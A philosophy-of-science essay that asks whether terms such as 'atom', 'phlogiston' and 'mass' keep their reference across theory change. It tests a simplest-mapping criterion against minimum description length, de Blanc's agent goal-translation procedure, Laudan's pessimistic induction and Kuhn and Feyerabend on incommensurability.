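# Do Scientific Terms Keep Their Reference When Theories Change? A Test of Simplest Mappings

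## What can happen to a word when its theory is replaced

When scientists give up a theory, they keep some of its words and drop others. Many nineteenth-century scientists thought atoms were indivisible, as the word's Greek root suggests. Physicists later found that atoms have parts and learned to split them, but they kept calling them atoms and still credited earlier chemists with being right that atoms exist. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that they thought left a body when it burned. Once they accepted that a burning body takes up oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist, rather than that they had been wrong about what it was like. Both words were associated with false beliefs, so false beliefs alone cannot explain why scientists kept "atom" and dropped "phlogiston".

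Philosophers discuss the difference in terms of reference, the relation between a word and the thing, kind or quantity it picks out, which is called its referent. A general word such as "whale" also has an extension, which is everything it correctly applies to. The extension of "whale" is all whales, including those nobody has ever seen. A sailor who mistakes a whale for an island does not change the word's extension. A successor theory is one that replaced an earlier theory and is now used to judge it, as the chemistry of oxygen is used to judge phlogiston chemistry.

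When a theory changes, people may come to believe something new about the same thing, or they may start using the old name for something else. The two look alike from outside, because in both cases scientists now deny a sentence they used to assert. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that the subject changed when Copernicus said that the earth moves, though most people would count this as a change of belief. People called Copernicus mad for saying it, and Kuhn held that part of what they meant by "earth" was a fixed position. On that reading Copernicus did not contradict them, because the word had changed its meaning.

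Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that "earth" can only refer to the thing on which we stand, whatever anyone believes about its motion, because there is nothing else nearby for the word to refer to. Norton compares this to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about five grams and a bag of coins weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, since it cannot hold 10.2. But when the candidates lie close together, a slight change in a definition is enough to pick out a different one. For example, y = x and y = sin x are different functions, though they almost coincide near zero.

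Norton argues that whether one finds the candidates sparse or crowded depends on one's prior sympathy with realism, and so expects no resolution of the dispute. That may be too pessimistic, because we can often look up whether a second candidate lies close to the first. For example, mineralogists list two minerals called "jade", while astronomers list only one earth.

### Four outcomes

A new theory can leave an old word in one of four positions.

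- The word keeps its referent. Niels Bohr's "electron" named the particle that physicists still call by that name, though a good deal of Bohr's early theory of it was false.
- The word turns out to have no referent, as with "phlogiston".
- The word turns out to have had two referents at once. Newtonian "mass" matches two distinct quantities in relativity theory, and Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), argued that nothing in the earlier usage chose between them.
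- The word turns out to have had a boundary that nobody had fixed. People who called whales "fish" had perhaps never settled whether the word took in every finned animal of the sea or only some of them.

The problem with "mass" affects every sentence in which a Newtonian used the word, while "fish" was a problem only for whales, not for herring. The usual account is that zoologists discovered that whales had never been fish, so earlier speakers were wrong to call them fish. Laporte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues instead that zoologists changed the use of the key words, so that "whales are mammals, not fish" is true by stipulation. If Laporte is right, a whaler who called a whale a fish was not mistaken.

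Philosophers also disagree about whether "phlogiston" refers to anything. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, points out that if a word refers to whatever was present when people first applied it, then "phlogiston" may refer to gas without oxygen. Papineau counts this against that theory of reference, taking it as plain that the word refers to nothing. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, is less sure of this and argues that some central terms of phlogiston theory can count as referring. So we cannot tell from the successor theory alone which of the four things has happened to a given word.

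### A test for the simplest mapping

One proposal for sorting words among these outcomes uses the simplest mapping from the old theory to the new one. A mapping is a rule that pairs expressions or states of one theory with those of another, and the simplest is the one with the lowest total complexity, counting both the length of the rule and the exceptions it leaves. According to the proposal, this mapping pairs each old word with whatever its users were talking about.

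There is some reason to expect this to work. If the early chemists were dealing with real atoms, most of what they recorded about the proportions in which elements combine should carry over under a short rule. The rule would map "atom" to "atom", with a few exceptions for claims about indivisibility. If a word named nothing, many sentences should need individual corrections.

But a mapping can also be simple because two theories share their equations, whether or not the new theory keeps the things the equations described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes an example that Henri Poincaré used in 1900. Augustin Fresnel's laws relate the light that strikes a boundary between two media to the light the boundary reflects. The same laws hold in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, though physicists came to read them as describing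 a field rather than vibrations of an ether. The shared equations alone do not show that Fresnel's "ether" named the electromagnetic field.

The proposal therefore needs to be tested against each episode. The test is to find the simplest mapping into the successor theory, note what it pairs the word with, if anything, and check whether the result agrees with independent evidence of what speakers meant. The proposal should get the awkward outcomes right as well as the easy ones. A word with two referents should have two mappings that are about equally simple, and a word with an unfixed boundary should have several that agree on ordinary cases but differ on borderline ones. One well-documented episode in which the simplest mapping pairs the word with the wrong thing would refute the proposal as a general rule, though it might still be useful as a rule of thumb.

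Evidence of what speakers meant comes from the samples and measurements they relied on, the beliefs they would not give up, and what they did when they learned of the new theory.

Samples give the clearest evidence. Biologists introduce a species name with a type specimen, a particular organism or fossil that they usually keep where others can consult it. Laporte cites Henry Fairfield Osborn, who published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905 and specified that it named the species to which a certain fossil belonged. Osborn could have been wrong about almost everything else about the animal and still have named that species. A quantity has no specimen to point to, so an instrument has to serve instead. Norton remarks that nobody can pick out temperature by pointing to a hot oven. One has to point to the mercury in a thermometer and explain what it measures, and that explanation already contains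 some theory.

Papineau offers three assumptions that might define "atom": atoms are the smallest parts of matter separable by chemical means, each element has its own species of atom, and atoms of different species combine in simple whole-number ratios. The list does not include indivisibility by any means, which would explain how the word survived the splitting of the atom. Scientists rarely say which of their assumptions are definitions and which are merely beliefs, and Papineau doubts that anything in their practice distinguishes the two. This is usually harmless, because the same thing satisfies both a short list of defining assumptions and a longer one. It matters when different lists lead to different referents, or when one list leads to a referent and another to none. The useful evidence then is which assumptions speakers kept when challenged, or what they said would persuade them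 that there was no such thing.

People's reactions to a new theory can be evidence of what an old term referred to. In 1913 the philosopher André Lalande wrote that the physicist Jean Perrin's experiments had proved atoms to be physical realities, and that an old philosophical question had received a positive solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the remark and adds that leading scientists who had doubted atoms came to accept them one after another. Lalande's comment makes sense only if Perrin's atoms were the ones people had been arguing about before. However, Laporte observes that scientists often refine a term in light of information nobody could have foreseen when it was introduced. In that case their reaction reflects a new decision and may tell us little about the old meaning. The historian who gathers any of this evidence also already knows the successor theory,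 so the evidence may not be fully independent of it.

### Laudan's argument from theory change

Much of the interest in these verdicts comes from the dispute over scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true and that the unobservable things they postulate exist. Hilary Putnam, who defended realism in the 1970s, argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. He also saw that failures of reference could undermine realism. If no term in the science of fifty years ago referred, then by induction no term now in use refers either, and it is hard to see what our theories could be approximately true of.

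Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued that the history of science does give realists trouble of this sort. He reconstructs their position on reference as four claims:

1. Theories in the mature sciences are successful.
2. A theory whose central terms refer will be successful.
3. If a theory is successful, we can reasonably infer that its central terms refer.
4. The central terms of theories in the mature sciences all refer.

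Reference is supposed to explain why a theory succeeds, and the theory's success is supposed to justify believing that its terms refer. Of the four claims, Laudan grants that the mature sciences are successful and rejects the other three. He takes success in a modest sense, meaning that a theory has worked well, explained a broad range of things and led to confirmed predictions.

He disputes the claim that referring theories succeed by pointing to some that failed for a long time. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for about thirty years before geologists modified and accepted it, and the atomic theory of the eighteenth century did so badly that most chemists abandoned it. A referring theory can fail because most of its claims about the things it refers to can still be wrong.

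The inference from success to reference is no better supported, and the main counterexample is the ether. In the 1830s and 1840s physicists used various ethers and subtle fluids to explain electricity, heat and light. Fresnel's theory of the optical ether led to the unexpected prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it. Laudan judges atomism in the same century a dismal failure by comparison. By the realists' own account of what exists, then, theories about things that don't exist were more successful than a theory about something real.

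A theory can be approximately true only if its central terms refer. No realist would call a theory of genes approximately true if there were nothing like genes. Laudan lists twelve theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, we now think, referred to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, and the theories of phlogiston and caloric. He guesses that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer, we could find half a dozen whose terms we think do not. If he is right, a theory's success is poor evidence that it is approximately true.

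The ratio of six to one is a guess, and critics have challenged it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Moti Mizrahi collected 124 instances of theories, drew 40 at random and found that scientists still accepted 72 per cent of those 40 and had abandoned 15 per cent. This is a better sample than a list of failures, but it cannot settle much, because the pessimist is worried about the theories that scientists still accept.

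Peter Lewis made a more damaging objection about base rates. Suppose that only 20 out of 1,000 theories are true, and that all the true theories and 5 per cent of the false ones succeed. Then 69 theories succeed, and 49 of them are false. Most successful theories are false in this example, yet success raises the chance that a theory is true from 2 per cent to about 29 per cent. So if true theories were once rare, we should expect a long list of successful but false theories, even if success is a fairly good sign of truth.

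Stathis Psillos reads the argument as an attempt to undercut the realist's reasons rather than to predict the fate of current science. If our present theories are true, then past theories that posited different things were false. Those theories succeeded anyway, so truth is not needed to explain success. On this reading, the quality of the cases matters more than their number, so it is important whether the ether is one of them.

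A realist may retreat to the claim that only some central terms of a successful theory refer. Laudan answers that this removes the reason for requiring new theories to keep the referents of old ones, which was a large part of what realists had defended. The realist may instead adopt a more generous account of reference. If a word refers to whatever caused the phenomena that people introduced it to explain, then rival theories of electricity are all about electricity. But then any word whose phenomena have a cause has a referent, and it becomes nearly impossible for a word to fail to refer. Adopting this account would beg the question, as would adopting one on which every change of theory changes the referent.

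Hardin and Rosenberg, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), suggest that a realist may either revise the account of reference or allow that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. Ladyman also doubts that successful reference is the key issue, and thinks that phlogiston theory described the causal structure of the world correctly to some extent. Realism could perhaps survive in this way, but we still wouldn't know what the phlogiston chemists had been talking about.

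Laudan offers no view of his own on that question. He uses the realist's notion of reference "without endorsing it" and adopts Putnam's classification, in which Bohr's "electron", Newton's "mass", Mendel's "gene" and Dalton's "atom" refer while "phlogiston" and "aether" do not. This is reasonable in an argument against realists, but the classification rests on Putnam's rule that a term refers if something approximately fits the theory's description of it. Without a measure of fit, a determined realist could use the rule to argue that "aether" refers, or a determined critic that "atom" does not.

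## How to compare mappings between two theories

One can compare two mappings by measuring the length of each one's rule and list of exceptions in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

In an invented example, an old catalogue lists 64 objects as fixed stars. With better telescopes, astronomers find that 61 are stars, one is a galaxy, one is a nebula and one is a cluster. The obvious mapping pairs "fixed star" with "star", which takes, say, 10 bits to write down, and then lists the three exceptions. Each exception takes 6 bits to pick out one of the 64 objects and 2 bits to pick one of the four kinds, so the exceptions take 24 bits and the whole mapping takes 34. A rival mapping uses a longer rule that sorts the objects by shape and spectrum. It gets all 64 right but takes 70 bits, so the first mapping is better despite its exceptions.

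The two mappings give different meanings to the old astronomers' term "fixed star". If it meant star, the astronomers made three mistakes. If it covered everything that the longer rule pairs it with, it referred to four kinds of thing and they made no mistakes. Comparing the mappings' costs is therefore a way to decide when earlier speakers were wrong and when their word just had a more complicated meaning.

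Which rule is simpler depends on the size of the catalogue. In a catalogue of 1,024 objects with the same proportion of misfits, the short rule would have 48 exceptions at 12 bits each and need 586 bits in total, so the 70-bit rule would be simpler. It seems odd that making the same mistake more often should change what a word meant, though someone who spent a career calling galaxies stars may well have meant the word to include them.

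Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, do this kind of calculation on a table that gives the weather on 14 Saturday mornings and marks each morning as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. They ask how few bits one person needs to send the marks to another who already has the weather. A decision tree (a branching series of questions about the weather) that gets every morning right takes 18.2 bits, plus 5.6 bits to report that no branch has exceptions. The total of 23.8 bits is more than the 14 bits needed to send the marks one by one. Their method selects a tree with no questions, which marks every morning as suitable, together with a list of the five exceptions. By their formulas, this takes about 16 bits.

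The general rule is the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced. As Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states its simplest version, the best hypothesis $H$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the data when one encodes them with its help. If the hypothesis gives probabilities, the data cost $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$ bits. An outcome to which it gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and an outcome to which it gave one eighth costs three. Being an exception is then a matter of degree.

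Quinlan and Rivest wanted trees that would classify new cases well, and they could check this on cases they had held back. We have no such check for an account of what past chemists meant. The principle's good record in prediction therefore does not show that it works for reference.

We need to consider the length of a mapping's rule as well as its fit, because a good fit tells us nothing if the rule can be any length. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies mappings that pair the inner states of a neural network with the steps of an algorithm. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. It also reports a perfect match between an algorithm for a grammatical task and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse,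 2019) addresses a similar problem about which physical systems count as computers, and proposes ranking rival mappings by the length of the shortest program that produces each one.

### Translating a goal between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the most explicit procedure for finding a mapping between an old model and a new one. It considers an artificial agent whose goal is defined in terms of the states of a model that the agent has since replaced. To pursue the goal, the agent has to work out what the old states correspond to in the new model, which is much the same problem as working out what an old term referred to.

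Both models are finite-state models with hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Both the move and the observation can be random. For each action $x$, each column of the matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. Each column of the matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of the observations in one state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. The two models must have the same actions and observations, because de Blanc treats these as fixed by the agent's body.

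The mapping φ must run from new states to old ones, because the goal assigns values only to old states and the agent has to translate a new state before valuing it. φ is stochastic, so it can map a new state to several old ones, each with a probability. The procedure also searches for a mapping from old states to new ones, φ⁻¹, that comes as close as possible to undoing φ. An exact inverse usually does not exist, since the models may have different numbers of states.

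A good pair of mappings lets us use each model to approximate the other's predictions. Suppose the agent is in some state of the new model and wants to predict the result of action $x$. It can translate the state into the old model with φ, make the prediction there with $T_0^x$, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined operation, written from right to left as $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, should be close to the new model's own prediction, $T_1^x$. Likewise, $\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $T_0^x$. Observations are the same in both models and need no translating back, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.

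De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is $\sum p\log(p/q)$. With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of extra bits one pays for encoding outcomes that follow $p$ in a code designed for $q$. It is zero if the two agree and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. Writing $D$ for the sum of the divergences over all the columns of a matrix, the procedure picks φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

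$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The paper prints $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the observation terms, but the sizes of those matrices do not match. The formula above follows the paper's explanation in words.)

Finally, the agent combines the mapping $\phi$ with its old utility function $U$, which gives a value to each old state. The new utility function, $U\circ\phi$, gives each new state the average value of the old states that $\phi$ pairs it with, weighted by their probabilities.

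Every term in the sum measures fit, and none penalizes a complicated φ, so the procedure measures only one of the two things needed to compare mappings, fit and simplicity. Sutter and colleagues' result does not apply directly, because φ can only be a table of probabilities, but the table grows quickly with the number of states. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) does penalize description length. It assigns a new or disputed piece of experience to whichever concept allows the shorter description of it, and concepts grow, split or merge as a result. Hu has to use upper bounds on description length, because no program can find the shortest description in every case.

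The infinite penalty is also a problem when comparing theories from the history of science. If the new model allows an observation that the old one ruled out, every φ gets an infinite penalty and the score cannot rank them. In a list of exceptions, the same observation would take a few bits to record. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) avoids this problem by measuring the error in a mapping between causal models with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is always finite.

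The procedure always returns a best mapping, even if the best is poor, so it cannot show that an old state corresponds to nothing. One would have to add a threshold for how good a mapping must be, or know in advance that a good translation exists. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which the hidden variables in one agent's model must be functions of those in another's. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has a related theorem about successful theories and their successors, with phlogiston as a test case.

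### Four locations become five

De Blanc tries the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can step left or right, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations.

To find φ, de Blanc used hill-climbing, which makes small changes to a random starting point and keeps those that improve the score. The search got stuck in several different places, and this was the best result of ten runs:

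| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps the new end locations to the old end locations. The new middle location has no counterpart, so φ splits it almost evenly between the two old locations on either side of the centre. The corridor is symmetrical, so the slight preference for one of them probably reflects where the search stopped.

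The old goal gives the four old locations the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. After translation, the five new locations have the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand at old location 2, the new values would have been 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, and the agent would have valued the middle location about half as much as new location 2.

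The fit is far from perfect. A step right from the new middle always leads to location 4, but the prediction through the old model gives this a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end nearly 0.5. With the published matrices, the sum is about 10 bits. Almost all of this comes from predictions about movement, because the mapping reproduces the observations nearly exactly.

Now suppose the goal had been to stand three steps from the left wall. In the old model this is the same place as the right end, so the old utility function would still have been 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the new model, location 4 is three steps from the left wall and location 5 is the right end. The procedure would still send the agent to location 5, because it had no information about which description the goal was meant to capture. De Blanc remarks that one might, by "stretching plausibility a bit", have the agent stop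 one step short of the end, but for a goal about distance that would be the right answer.

The mapping follows the right end because the agent can see walls and cannot see distances. At new location 4 it sees neither end, whereas at old location 4 it always saw the right end, so pairing the two would make the sum infinite. Even if φ left a 1 per cent chance that new location 4 was old location 3, that single observation would add 6.6 bits to the sum. So if two descriptions once picked out the same thing and now pick out different things, the best-scoring mapping follows the one that the instruments respond to, though a speaker may have meant the other. The corridor is invented, so it cannot refute the proposal about scientific terms, but a historical case with the same structure could.

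### The choice of data and language

A different instrument can give a different mapping. Suppose the corridor and the goal stayed the same, but instead of seeing the walls, the agent had a dial that showed its distance from the left wall as 0, 1, 2, or "3 or more" steps. To reproduce the new observations exactly, a mapping would then have to send new locations 4 and 5 both to old location 4. With such a mapping, the agent would be equally satisfied in either place.

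With a scientific theory, one has to decide whether the data include everything its supporters asserted or only what they measured. The claim that atoms are indivisible is an exception only if the data include assertions as well as the weights of combining substances. One also has to decide how heavily to weight the data. De Blanc's sum counts each state and action once, however rarely the agent encounters them. Quinlan and Rivest tried giving the data 2 and 8 times their usual weight. On one set of data, this increased the size of the decision tree from 15 leaves to 35 and then 71, while the error rate on new cases fell from 17.9 per cent to 11.5 and then rose slightly to 12.0. They admitted that they had little theory to justify any weight other than 1.

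The language used to write the rules also matters. Suppose the new astronomy had a short word, "skypoint", for anything that looks like a point of light to the naked eye. Mapping "fixed star" to "skypoint" would then take 10 bits, with no exceptions, and would be simpler than the 34-bit mapping to "star". Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares this sort of problem to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue" only in a language that has "green" as a basic word and has to define "grue".

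The choice of programming language may determine which of two mappings is simpler, although the invariance theorem is usually cited to show that the choice doesn't matter. The theorem limits the difference between the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages to a constant, because one can always add a translator from one language to the other. The constant becomes negligible with enough data, but Grünwald points out that with small samples the result may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that if one fixes the data and then chooses the languages, the difference can be as large as one likes. A historian has one old theory and one successor, and can't expect more data about what the old speakers meant. Two mappings may differ by 36 bits, as in the star catalogue, while a translator between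 programming languages can easily take thousands.

A better reply is to say which language to use. The philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties are perfectly natural, which roughly means they belong to the basic structure of the world. As *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains, Lewis ranked other properties by the length of their shortest definition in perfectly natural terms, and held that a good interpretation of a language balances fit with what speakers say against the naturalness of what their words pick out. This is very close to the simplest-mapping proposal with the language specified, and it would rule out "skypoint" as a basic word.

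However, nobody has a list of the perfectly natural properties. In practice we would have to use the vocabulary of our best current theory, which physicists may change. The verdict on a word that nobody has used for two centuries could then change too, even without new evidence about the people who used it. Definitions of "whale" or "jade" in terms of fundamental physics would also be enormously long, and a small difference between two such definitions would be hard to estimate, let alone trust. It is safer to use the vocabularies that scientists in the field work with, and to accept a verdict only if the same mapping is best by a good margin in all of them.

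## The argument that no mapping preserves meaning

Ranking mappings by simplicity assumes that at least one of them pairs an old word with something its users could have meant. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend argued that after a deep change of theory, no such pairing may exist. They called the old and new theories incommensurable, a term from geometry for lengths that have no common measure, such as the side and the diagonal of a square.

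Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, attacks the view that scientists explain an old theory by deducing it from a better one, with the old words keeping their meanings throughout. He argues that a theory's principles fix what its main terms mean. A new and better theory usually contradicts some of those principles, so scientists who accept it give them up. They therefore give up the old meanings too, even if they keep the words. He meant this to apply only to very general theories such as mechanics, and not to generalizations like "all ravens are black".

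His most detailed example is impetus. Aristotle held that anything in motion needs something to keep it moving, which makes it hard to explain why a stone keeps flying after it leaves the hand. Some medieval philosophers answered that the hand gives the stone an inner force, called impetus, which pushes it along until the air and the stone's weight use up the force. In empty space, with nothing acting on the stone, the impetus would stay constant. This looks like Newton's first law, and people proposed measuring impetus as mass times velocity, which is also the measure of Newtonian momentum.

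Feyerabend tries two ways of connecting "impetus" to Newton's terms. One is to define impetus in those terms. Momentum has the right size but the wrong role, because impetus is supposed to cause motion and momentum results from it. A force would have the right role, but by Newton's second law the force on a body moving at constant velocity is zero. The other is to leave the meanings of "impetus" and "momentum" unchanged and claim, as a matter of fact, that there is impetus wherever there is momentum. A Newtonian has to reject this claim because it implies that something is pushing every moving body along. Feyerabend calls two theories incommensurable when neither a definition nor a true statement of fact can connect the main concept of one to the terms of the other.

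The search for a simplest mapping would probably still pair "impetus" with "momentum", a short rule that gets the quantities right, and list the claims about causes as exceptions. If Feyerabend is right, that pairing is wrong.

Feyerabend says much the same about mass and temperature. A body's Newtonian mass does not depend on the coordinate system, whereas in relativity, as he reads it, mass is a relation between the body and a coordinate system. The measured values agree at low speeds, but he denies that they are values of the same quantity. The older concept of temperature depends on a strict law that heat never flows by itself from cold to hot, but in the molecular theory it occasionally does.

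### Kuhn's two versions

Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from relativity theory for bodies that move much more slowly than light. In a passage that Norton quotes, Kuhn calls this derivation "spurious". He argues that it yields equations that look like Newton's, but their symbols still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Getting Newton's laws requires redefining the symbols, and nothing in relativity theory justifies doing so. Kuhn adds that the two sets of symbols cannot have identical referents, because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy.

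That last step is circular. If there is only one quantity, and Newton was wrong to think it was always conserved, then the derived equations are about the same quantity as Newton's. Kuhn's argument about the moving earth is circular in the same way.

Kuhn (1990) later weakened his claim in *The Road Since Structure*, limiting incommensurability mainly to words for kinds and to the places where two classifications differ. He holds that no two kinds can share members unless one includes the other. No dog is also a cat, for example, and people who found an animal that was both would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word for it. He suggests the duck-billed platypus might require such a change.

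"Planet" breaks this rule. Followers of Ptolemy counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus counted the earth but not the sun or the moon. The two kinds overlap and neither includes the other, so a single classification cannot hold both. Kuhn concludes that nobody can state in Ptolemy's vocabulary what Copernicus meant by "planets travel around the sun". In Ptolemy's sense of "planet", the sentence would imply that the sun travels around itself.

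Kuhn did not think that every astronomical word had this trouble. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, reports that Kuhn thought we could trace individual bodies such as Mars through the Copernican revolution, since each has a continuous history that lets us check whether people are still applying its name to the same thing. Kinds have no such history, and on Kuukkanen's reading, Kuhn takes a general word to refer to the collection of things it covers, and that collection changed in the revolution.

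Even for kinds, this barrier is weaker than it sounds. Kuhn borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons, who points out that French has no single sentence for "the cat sat on the mat" because it divides floor coverings into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on. But Kuhn grants that for each occasion on which the English sentence is true, some French sentence refers to the same things. A rule for choosing the French word on each occasion is a mapping in the sense that matters here. A Copernican can likewise list the seven bodies that Ptolemy called planets. The list loses the expectation that the seven are alike and obey the same laws, which may be what Kuhn most wanted to preserve, but it still identifies the things the word covered.

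### Testing the premises

Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, recounts that the idea that a theory fixes the meanings of its own terms arose partly from failed attempts to define them by observation. Nobody can define "electron" by pointing to one. Even "soluble" is hard to define by what people observe, because a lump of sugar is soluble even when it is nowhere near water. By the mid-1950s the logical positivists, who wanted to tie all meaning to experience, had accepted that some theoretical terms get their meaning only through other theoretical terms. If so, changing a theory can change what its terms mean.

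Feyerabend's argument also requires that the principle scientists give up be one that fixed the term's meaning, not merely something they believed. This is plausible for "impetus", which philosophers introduced as the cause of continued motion, but much less so for "atom", if indivisibility was never part of its definition. Norton notes that Feyerabend later allowed some changes of theory to leave meanings unchanged. Feyerabend said that a slightly different gravitational potential does not call for new concepts, any more than rubber bands of different strengths call for different concepts of "rubber band". Norton cannot see how this fits with the claim that meanings come from the theory, and Feyerabend does seem to need a way to tell which changes alter meanings.

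The premise that the new theory contradicts the old one is also a problem for Feyerabend, because two sentences contradict each other only if their words mean the same. If "force" changed its meaning between the impetus theory and Newton's, then "a force drives every moving body" may be true in the old sense and false in the new one. Feyerabend anticipates this objection. He suggests restating the argument with "cause" in place of "force", and says that a critic who claims "cause" has changed its meaning too will end up conceding his conclusion. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks meanings never change, but his own argument starts from a contradiction between the theories, and there is none if all the words have changed meaning. Sankey (1991), in *Feyerabend and the Description Theory of Reference*, attributes the problem to an assumption that a term refers to whatever fits a description,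 and objects that this hides the conflict between theories and rules out fixing reference by pointing.

A third reply is that meanings do change, but that this doesn't matter much. The logician Gottlob Frege had distinguished a word's referent from its sense, which is roughly the way the word presents the referent. In 1967 Israel Scheffler used the distinction to argue that a term's sense could vary from theory to theory while its referent stayed the same. Norton's example is Jerusalem. Jews, Christians and Muslims describe the city in ways that rest on contradictory beliefs, but they agree about where it is on the map. If scientists with rival theories likewise refer to the same things, they can contradict each other after all.

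Scheffler's reply shows that reference can survive a change of sense, but not that it does so in any given case. Feyerabend thought that a concept of force tied to Aristotle's laws would denote nothing according to Newton's theory. On that view "impetus" refers to nothing, as is usually thought of "phlogiston", and neither does any other word whose meaning includes a false principle. Kuhn's example of "planet" is about reference as much as sense. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* seems to take the right middle position. It accepts that the reference of such words can change, but argues that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory changes it.

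### Comparing without translating

Both philosophers denied that they were making science irrational. Best (2015), in *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning*, points out that incommensurable theories can still be comparable, as incommensurable lengths are. For example, the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, but the diagonal is longer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes Feyerabend's favourite case, Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Scientists had known about it for a long time, but it became evidence against the older thermodynamics only when Einstein used the molecular theory to predict its statistical character and Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. Nobody had to translate one theory into the other to see that the older one could not explain the motion.

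Feyerabend also offers a general test of predictive success. Suppose we build a theory into a robot without sense organs and tell it the initial conditions in some domain. The theory is a good instrument of prediction if the robot then reacts just like people who have learned their way around that domain without ever hearing of the theory. The test compares only behaviour, so it doesn't depend on what anyone's words mean.

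This may be enough for choosing between theories, but it doesn't show what the users of the losing theory were talking about. De Blanc's procedure scores a mapping by how well each model reproduces the other's predictions, so two incommensurable theories could get an excellent score, as mechanics with impetus and mechanics with momentum probably would for a stone in empty space. A good score is therefore not enough to show that two words share a referent.

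### Dense and sparse referents

Norton thinks the two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about which other referents are available. He imagines the possible referents of a term as forming a space, with similar ones close together. In a dense space, every candidate has others as close to it as you like. Fractions are dense in this way. For example, 22/7 and 355/113 are both good approximations to π, but they are different numbers, and even the slightest change to either gives another number. If the possible referents of "mass" were this dense, any change in what physicists say about mass would make the word refer to a neighbouring quantity instead.

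In a sparse space there are gaps, as there are between the possible contents of Norton's bag of five-gram coins. It would take a reading of about 55 grams to make us say eleven coins instead of ten. A theory can be wrong about its subject to a similar extent and still be about it. Newtonian and relativistic physics give the moon the same mass, to within errors that we can scarcely measure, and that mass enters into laws of the same form. Norton thinks this is enough for them to refer to the same property of the moon, whatever they say about conservation. (Relativity in fact offers two quantities that match Newton's at low speeds, so "mass" may have a closer neighbour than he allows.)

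Norton gives a similar answer on temperature. In both the older thermodynamics and statistical physics, temperature is the one parameter that determines whether two bodies stay unchanged when they can exchange heat. Statistical physics adds that a body at temperature $T$ has energy $E$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where $k$ is a constant, so its energy fluctuates. For anything large enough to see, the fluctuations are far too small to notice, and Norton finds no similar quantity that the older physicists could have meant instead.

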